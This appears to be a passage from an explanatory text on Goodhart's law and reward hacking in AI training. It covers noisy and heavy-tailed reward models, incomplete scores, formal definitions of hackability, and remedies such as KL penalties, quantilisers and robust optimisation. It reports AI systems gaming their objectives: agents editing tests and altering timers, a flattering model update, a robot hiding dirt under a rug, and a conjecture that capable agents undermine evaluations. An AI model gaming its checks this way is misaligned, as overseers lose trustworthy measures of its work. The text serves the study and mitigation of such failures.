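The earlier cases include all four forms. A spam rule that gets ten messages right by luck is regressional, and a reward model that favours ever longer answers is extremal. Rationing wedding rings to lower the birth rate is causal, and the case of publishers who write angrier posts to rank higher on Facebook is adversarial. Most of the theorems concern the regressional and extremal forms, which can occur even if nobody reacts to the score.

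### When half of a high score is luck

Suppose that a model writes many answers and an evaluator gives each one a score *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the answer's true value and *X* is an error. Both follow a bell curve with an average of zero, and the error is independent of the true value. Gao and colleagues give the formula for the average true value of answers that score *u*:

*u* × Var(*V*) / [Var(*V*) + Var(*X*)]

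If the two variances are equal, answers that score 4 have, on average, 2 points of true value and 2 points of luck. This is because *V* and *X* then behave identically, so on average they contribute equally to a high score.

Random scoring errors reduce the gain from picking the top scorer but do not turn it into a loss. The best of 1,000 answers would be about 3.2 standard deviations better than average with a perfect evaluator, and the top scorer is still about 2.3 better with this noisy one. Gao and colleagues point out that if such errors were the only problem, true quality would always rise with the score. The fall in quality they measured in chat assistants must therefore have another cause.

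Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional form unavoidable, but *Embedded Agency* notes that it seems the easiest to correct, because one can discount each score for its likely error. Suppose a noisy evaluator, whose errors vary as much as the true values, gives one answer 10 points, and a more careful evaluator, with a quarter of that error variance, gives another answer 8 points. The discounted scores are 5 and 6.4, so the second answer is the better choice. Weather models trained on squared error underestimate the intensity of storms because of a similar discount.

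### Rare but enormous errors

The calculation changes if a few errors are enormous. Under a bell curve, extreme values are so rare that they hardly matter. A distribution, such as that of financial returns, has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, as the required score rises, the average true value of the options that reach it can fall back to the average of all options, so that selection achieves nothing. They assume that the error is independent of the true value and has a heavy tail (in a slightly stricter sense than defined above), and that the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail.

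An invented example shows how. Take the noisy evaluator above, and suppose that one answer in 1,000 also triggers a fault that adds a huge number of points. The faults vary so much in size that the answer with the largest one always wins:

| Answers to choose from | Chance that at least one is faulty | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.60 |
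| 1,000 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

With 10,000 answers, the evaluator picks the one with the largest fault, which is unrelated to quality, so the winner is on average as good as an answer chosen at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal.

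An imperfect score is not always dangerous. If large errors are rare enough, errors are independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then raising the required score makes the average true value grow without limit.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts. Most of the scores roughly followed a bell curve, and an automated search for unusually high-scoring text found nothing extreme enough to cause the catastrophic case. This suggests the errors also had light tails, although both models were small and the search covered only a tiny part of all possible texts.

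If reward models have light-tailed errors, the decline that Gao's team measured needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in those experiments depended on the quality of the answer. Suppose an evaluator scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large errors on mediocre ones. Its errors average zero and have no heavy tail, but if they vary enough, almost all of the highest scores will go to mediocre answers that it happened to overrate. Developers who want to know whether a reward model is safe to optimise should therefore check which answers it misjudges, as well as how badly.

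### When the score leaves something out

A score with no random error can also fail if it omits something people value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a machine that controls several features of the world. People want more of every feature, but resources are limited and the score counts only some of the features.

Imagine a school that can teach for up to 100 hours, with *a* hours of mathematics and *b* hours of everything else. The value of its teaching is √*a* + √*b*, so the early hours of each matter most. The exam covers only mathematics, so the school's score is simply *a*. It starts with 10 hours of mathematics, 50 of other subjects and 40 unused:

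| Mathematics (counted) | Other subjects (not counted) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 10.2 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

At first the school can teach more mathematics in the unused hours, so the score and the value rise together, and anyone who checked the exam then would have found it an excellent proxy. After 50 hours, each extra hour of mathematics replaces an hour of other teaching. Every hour raises the score by one point, but the final hour lowers the value by almost a full unit because it eliminates the last of the other teaching. The school ends up slightly worse off than when it began.

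Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles at a final state, every feature missing from the score ends at its lowest possible level. Their main theorem covers worlds in which increasing any feature eventually takes more resources than the gain justifies, for example because of diminishing returns. In such a world, fully optimising an incomplete score can push value below any given level, if an omitted feature can fall far enough. The school's value cannot fall below 10, because hours cannot be negative. A much worse outcome would require an omitted feature that can keep getting worse, such as a debt.

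The theorem assumes that nobody changes the score and that the machine optimises it to the limit. The paper's example is a social media feed whose score includes only two of four things: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Whichever two it includes, value eventually falls below its starting level. Conference reviewers questioned how well the results apply to current real-world settings, according to NeurIPS's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). Their doubt is fair, since companies do stop training and change their scores. But the theorem shows why a proxy's good record under light optimisation is weak evidence of how it will perform under heavy optimisation.

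### Why a completely safe proxy is rare

One could hope for a proxy so good that improving it never does harm. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give this idea an exact form. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. If *J*₁ is a policy's average true reward and *J*₂ its average score, the score is hackable when there are two policies π and π′ such that

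*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) but *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

If there is no such pair, the score is unhackable, and a change of policy that raises it can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A score that counts only the attic is hackable because cleaning the attic alone scores 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 but is worth twice as much to the owner. A score that counts both the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. The kitchen is worth no more than either of the counted rooms, so omitting it can create ties but cannot reverse a ranking.

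This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half of the time and otherwise does nothing, so its average score and average true reward are both 0.5. Another policy always cleans only the kitchen, for a score of 0 and a true reward of 1. The worse policy now has the higher score.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the available policies include every small variation on some policy, a score is unhackable only if it is constant, and so useless, or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Both the score and the true reward are weighted sums of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, so each rises most steeply in one fixed direction as those frequencies change. If the two directions differ even slightly, some small change to the policy will raise the score while lowering the true reward. Restricting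 the agent to policies that already score well does not help, because small variations are still possible among them.

When an agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, useful unhackable scores almost always exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in the original proof by excluding one degenerate case. It also extends the theory to agents that plan with an imperfect model of their surroundings, such as a simulator. For these agents too, some change of policy will almost always look better in the model but be worse in reality, and even a finite list of policies offers no general guarantee against this. Google guarded against this kind of error by testing its data-centre scheduling rule on live machines after developing it in a simulator.

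These theorems do not show that optimising a hackable score will go wrong, because the definition counts any reversal, however small, and any policy, however unlikely. It even counts the case of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, since that policy would be valuable but score low. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which agents trained on deliberately flawed rewards hacked them in five of nine settings. All nine rewards were presumably hackable under the strict definition, so it is little help in predicting which ones will fail.

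*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to practice. It starts from a reference policy, such as the way people already drive, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. Hacking then means that optimising the proxy produces a lower true reward than the reference policy does. If the school's original timetable is the reference, 100 hours of mathematics counts as hacking because the value drops from 10.2 to 10.0. The definition ignores missed gains, so 99 hours doesn't count, even though the value is 10.9 and the school could have had 14.1.

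### When a task has more qualities than the evaluation covers

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the economics of employees with several tasks to AI agents. In its model, an agent divides limited effort among the many qualities of its work, but an evaluation covers only some of those qualities. The agent's behaviour depends partly on the evaluation, with weight *λ*, and partly on how far it has internalised the real goal, with weight 1 − *λ*.

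Wang and Huang prove that such an agent never puts more effort than is ideal into the qualities the evaluation misses, usually puts in less, and always produces less total value than it could. In the school example, if the exam gives mathematics the same weight that people do, the model predicts 80 hours of mathematics and 20 of everything else at *λ* = 0.5, and 99 and 1 at *λ* = 0.9. Making the agent care more about the goal itself therefore protects the qualities the evaluation misses.

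Developers can also use this formula before release. For each quality, they divide the weight that drives the agent by the weight people would give it. If raters reward pleasant answers more than the developers want, and accurate ones less, the ratio predicts that the agent will put too much effort into pleasing the user, which is sycophancy. However, someone has to list the qualities and estimate the weights first.

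A second proved result concerns agents with many tools. Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds at least one quality to check, and that a fixed share of the pairs of tools add another, because their results have to fit together. If every pair adds one, 10 tools create 55 qualities to check and 100 tools create 5,050. A team that can run five checks per tool covers 91% of the qualities with 10 tools but only 10% with 100. As tools are added, coverage shrinks towards zero unless the number of checks grows as fast as the number of pairs.

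This fits the finding that coding agents pass tests of separate features but fail when the features have to work together. However, the proof counts all qualities equally, and many pairs of tools may hardly matter. Wang and Huang also treat a single overall score as covering only one quality, which is too pessimistic when the score weighs everything correctly, as winning does in Go.

In the paper's most alarming claim, Wang and Huang conjecture that above some level of capability, an agent will begin to put effort into weakening the evaluation itself, and that making it more capable could then leave its users worse off. They offer a partial argument, which relies on an extra assumption and an unproved step, and they report no experiments. Agents have already tampered with evaluations by editing tests and altering timers, but these cases don't establish that there is a capability threshold.

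### Staying close to known behaviour

If a proxy works for ordinary behaviour but fails at extremes, the obvious remedy is to keep the system near ordinary behaviour. Developers of chat assistants do this by subtracting from the reward a penalty based on the KL divergence from the starting model. Kwa and colleagues show that whether this penalty can limit the damage depends on the tails of the proxy's error distribution.

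Suppose the starting model's chance of giving an answer that scores above *t* is 1/*t*³, a heavy tail. If training makes answers above 1,000 appear 1% of the time, the average score rises by about 10 points or more, with a divergence of only 0.15. Answers above a million produce the same gain if they appear once in 100,000 answers, and the divergence falls to 0.0003. A model can thus reach any average score while remaining almost identical to the starting model. With a light tail, where the chance is e^(−*t*), the divergence stays close to 10 in both cases, so the penalty limits the gain.

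Developers can avoid heavy tails by capping the score, but this causes a new problem when extreme values reflect real differences in outcome. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading agent with a capped reward has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

A penalty on actions can also miss their consequences, since a driver who turns the wheel slightly too far for one second can end up in a ditch. Occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO) therefore penalises the agent for differing from the reference policy in which situations it reaches and what it does there. If the proxy correlates with the true reward, ORPO's objective is a lower limit on how much the agent improves on the reference policy.

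All these methods give up discoveries far from what people already do. A strict penalty for unusual moves would have discouraged both the boat's circling in the lagoon and AlphaGo's Move 37.

### Stopping early and choosing at random

Stopping early takes less effort. In the school example, the best moment to stop is at 50 hours of mathematics, but developers couldn't tell this from the exam score, because it rises by one point with each hour both before and after. They need a measure of the goal that is independent of the score. OpenAI's trial of its flattering GPT-4o update failed partly because it relied on the same thumbs-up clicks as the training.

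True reward can also collapse suddenly. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which it rose along with the proxy, then collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Occasional checks may come too late to catch the best version of the model, so developers should save copies throughout training.

Another way to limit optimisation is to use a quantiliser, which picks at random from the best-scoring share *q* of options instead of always choosing the top scorer. The options come from a trusted source, such as the ways people usually do a task. Skalse and colleagues list quantilisers, which they credit to Taylor (2016), among the alternatives to maximising a reward. A quantiliser can make any kind of option at most 1/*q* times as common as it was in the source, so choosing from the top 1% multiplies the risk of a rare disaster by at most 100.

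In the earlier example with one faulty answer in 1,000, a random choice from the top tenth of a very large set of answers is faulty 1% of the time and has an average true value of 1.23. A random choice from the top hundredth is faulty 10% of the time but averages 1.72, which is better than any row in the table. A random choice from the top thousandth is always faulty and averages zero. The method works well if *q* is well above the share of faulty options, but developers rarely know that share. Kwa's theorem also applies, since it covers an agent that picks at random among all options above a required score. With heavy-tailed errors, the choice is safe only while the required score stays moderate.

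The trusted source also has to be safe. If one ordinary action in 1,000 causes serious harm, a quantiliser that picks from the top hundredth of actions could cause it up to 10% of the time. An agent that makes thousands of such choices in a row would multiply the risk again.

### Treating the objective as evidence about the goal

The remedies above limit how far a machine pursues its score, but others change how it interprets that score. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cites 2017 work by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on inverse reward design, which treats a reward as an observation of what its designer meant. The agent infers which goals could have led the designer to write that reward for the situations they had in mind. It then avoids actions that are good under one plausible goal and terrible under another.

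The CoastRunners boat illustrates this (the numbers are invented). Its designers rewarded points, perhaps because they wanted points or because boats that race well usually score more points. If points are the goal, circling the lagoon is worth 10 and finishing the race is worth 8. If racing is the goal, circling is worth 0 and finishing is worth 10. If *p* is the probability that points are the goal, circling is worth 10*p* on average and finishing is worth 8*p* + 10(1 − *p*), so the agent should circle only if *p* is above about 83%.

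Assistance games extend this idea to an agent that works alongside a person. Both are supposed to serve the person's goal, but only the person knows it, so the agent has a reason to watch, ask questions and accept correction. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists related methods that learn a reward from people's comparisons or their answers to well-chosen questions.

These methods need a list of possible goals that includes the right one. If finishing the race is not part of any goal on the boat's list, uncertainty about which listed goal is right will not lead the boat to finish. The agent also needs a sound idea of how people express their wishes. An agent that treats every thumbs-up as proof of a good answer will still learn to flatter users.

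People can also correct the objective as they go. In the school example, an extra hour of mathematics is at first worth about 0.16 units of value and an extra hour of other subjects about 0.07, so mathematics is the right thing to count. At 50 hours each, an extra hour of either is worth 0.07, and the exam should change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a score that counts the most valuable features is reliable near the current state, provided the machine does not waste resources. By changing the score often enough, people can make a series of real improvements.

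They also show that without that condition, the machine may sacrifice any amount of an uncounted feature for a tiny gain in a counted one, so the only policy with no risk of loss is to switch it off immediately. Even a machine that wastes nothing must change the world slowly enough for people to react and must not stop them from changing its score. Wiener raised both worries about the bottle factory. One could instead require the machine to keep every uncounted feature as it was. All its gains would then be real, but someone would have to identify those features and find a way to hold them steady.

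*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a flawed reward function. Under its assumptions, a policy optimal for the repaired reward performs at least as well as the reference policy on the true reward. This guarantee is useful, but a policy could meet it and still be far from the best available.

Gans gives a reason to keep some preferences out of training. If developers train a model to reflect how serious one user considers each kind of error, it may stop distinguishing between cases that this user would treat alike. Another user might need that distinction, and no later adjustment can restore it. A model trained only to give accurate probabilities keeps the distinction, so a hospital or a company can change its priorities without retraining the model. This conclusion depends on a mathematical condition that some common ways of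 weighting errors do not meet. The approach also helps only if the model predicts the right thing, since even an accurate forecast of a patient's medical costs does not measure how ill the patient is.

### Preparing for the worst plausible goal

In robust optimisation, designers treat their score, the proxy, as only roughly right and look for behaviour that would do well under many possible true goals. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider every reward that has a given correlation *r* with the proxy under a reference policy. They train the agent to do as well as possible under whichever of these rewards is least favourable to it.

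Their calculation gives a guaranteed minimum improvement over the reference policy. Let *m* be the gain in the proxy, measured in standard deviations, and let χ² measure how much the agent's situations and actions differ from those of the reference policy. The true reward then improves by at least

*rm* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *m*²)

again in standard deviations. Suppose that *r* is 0.6 and the proxy rises by 1. The smallest change in behaviour that could produce this gain has a χ² of 1, and the guaranteed improvement is then 0.6. If χ² is 1.25, the guarantee falls to 0.2. If χ² is 2, it is −0.2, so the agent could be worse than the reference policy even though its score is just as high. The formula therefore puts a price on unusual behaviour, and the price goes up as the proxy becomes less reliable.

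Liu and colleagues tested the method in five simulated environments where reward hacking is known to occur. It had better worst-case results than ORPO throughout, partly because it trains the agent for the worst case. Its average rewards were also higher and varied less over a wide range of correlations between proxy and true reward, which is better evidence for the method. In another version, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so developers can see the worst plausible goal and which faults in the score would do the most damage.

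The guarantee covers only situations that the reference policy has encountered. If people never drive on ice, data on their driving can't show how well the proxy works there, and the worst plausible reward for driving on ice can be arbitrarily low. Developers also have to choose *r* without seeing the true reward. The guarantee is false if they set it too high, but a value that is too low means the agent hardly departs from what people already do.

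### Penalising known exploits

The most direct remedy is to find out how an agent cheats and penalise that behaviour. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested this on a simulated robot in a room of 25 squares, four of them dirty. The robot could carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. Both methods raised the score, because it was based on a sensor that counted the squares that didn't look dirty.

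A robot trained only on the sensor's score covered two squares and delivered no dirt. Osei then trained another with a penalty for covering dirt and for holding undelivered dirt at the end of a run. Both robots reached the same final sensor reading:

| | Sensor score only | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor reading | 23 | 23 |
| Squares covered with a rug | 2 | 0 |
| Dirt delivered to the bin | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

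In this small world, the gain in the sensor's score always equals the dirt delivered plus the number of penalised acts. A hard limit of *K* such acts would therefore keep the dirt delivered within *K* of that gain. The penalised robot gained 3 points, delivered 2 units of dirt and was still carrying 1 at the end, so it had stopped hiding dirt, but one of its points did not come from delivering dirt.

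Besides being penalised for the exploit, the second robot trained for longer, and half of each batch of training examples could come from demonstrations of cleaning without the exploit. In an earlier version, newer experience gradually overwrote these demonstrations, and the robot's real performance fell back towards that of the unpenalised one. The robot evidently needed to be able to learn the harder, legitimate method as well as be penalised for the exploit.

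The test used a single room layout, and Osei, who had built the room, knew both ways to cheat. The guarantee depends on that knowledge, because a penalty that exactly measures the gap between score and goal is as good as a measure of the goal. Nobody has a complete list of exploits for a coding agent or a chat assistant. Developers can penalise the exploits they have found, but the guarantee does not cover those they haven't.
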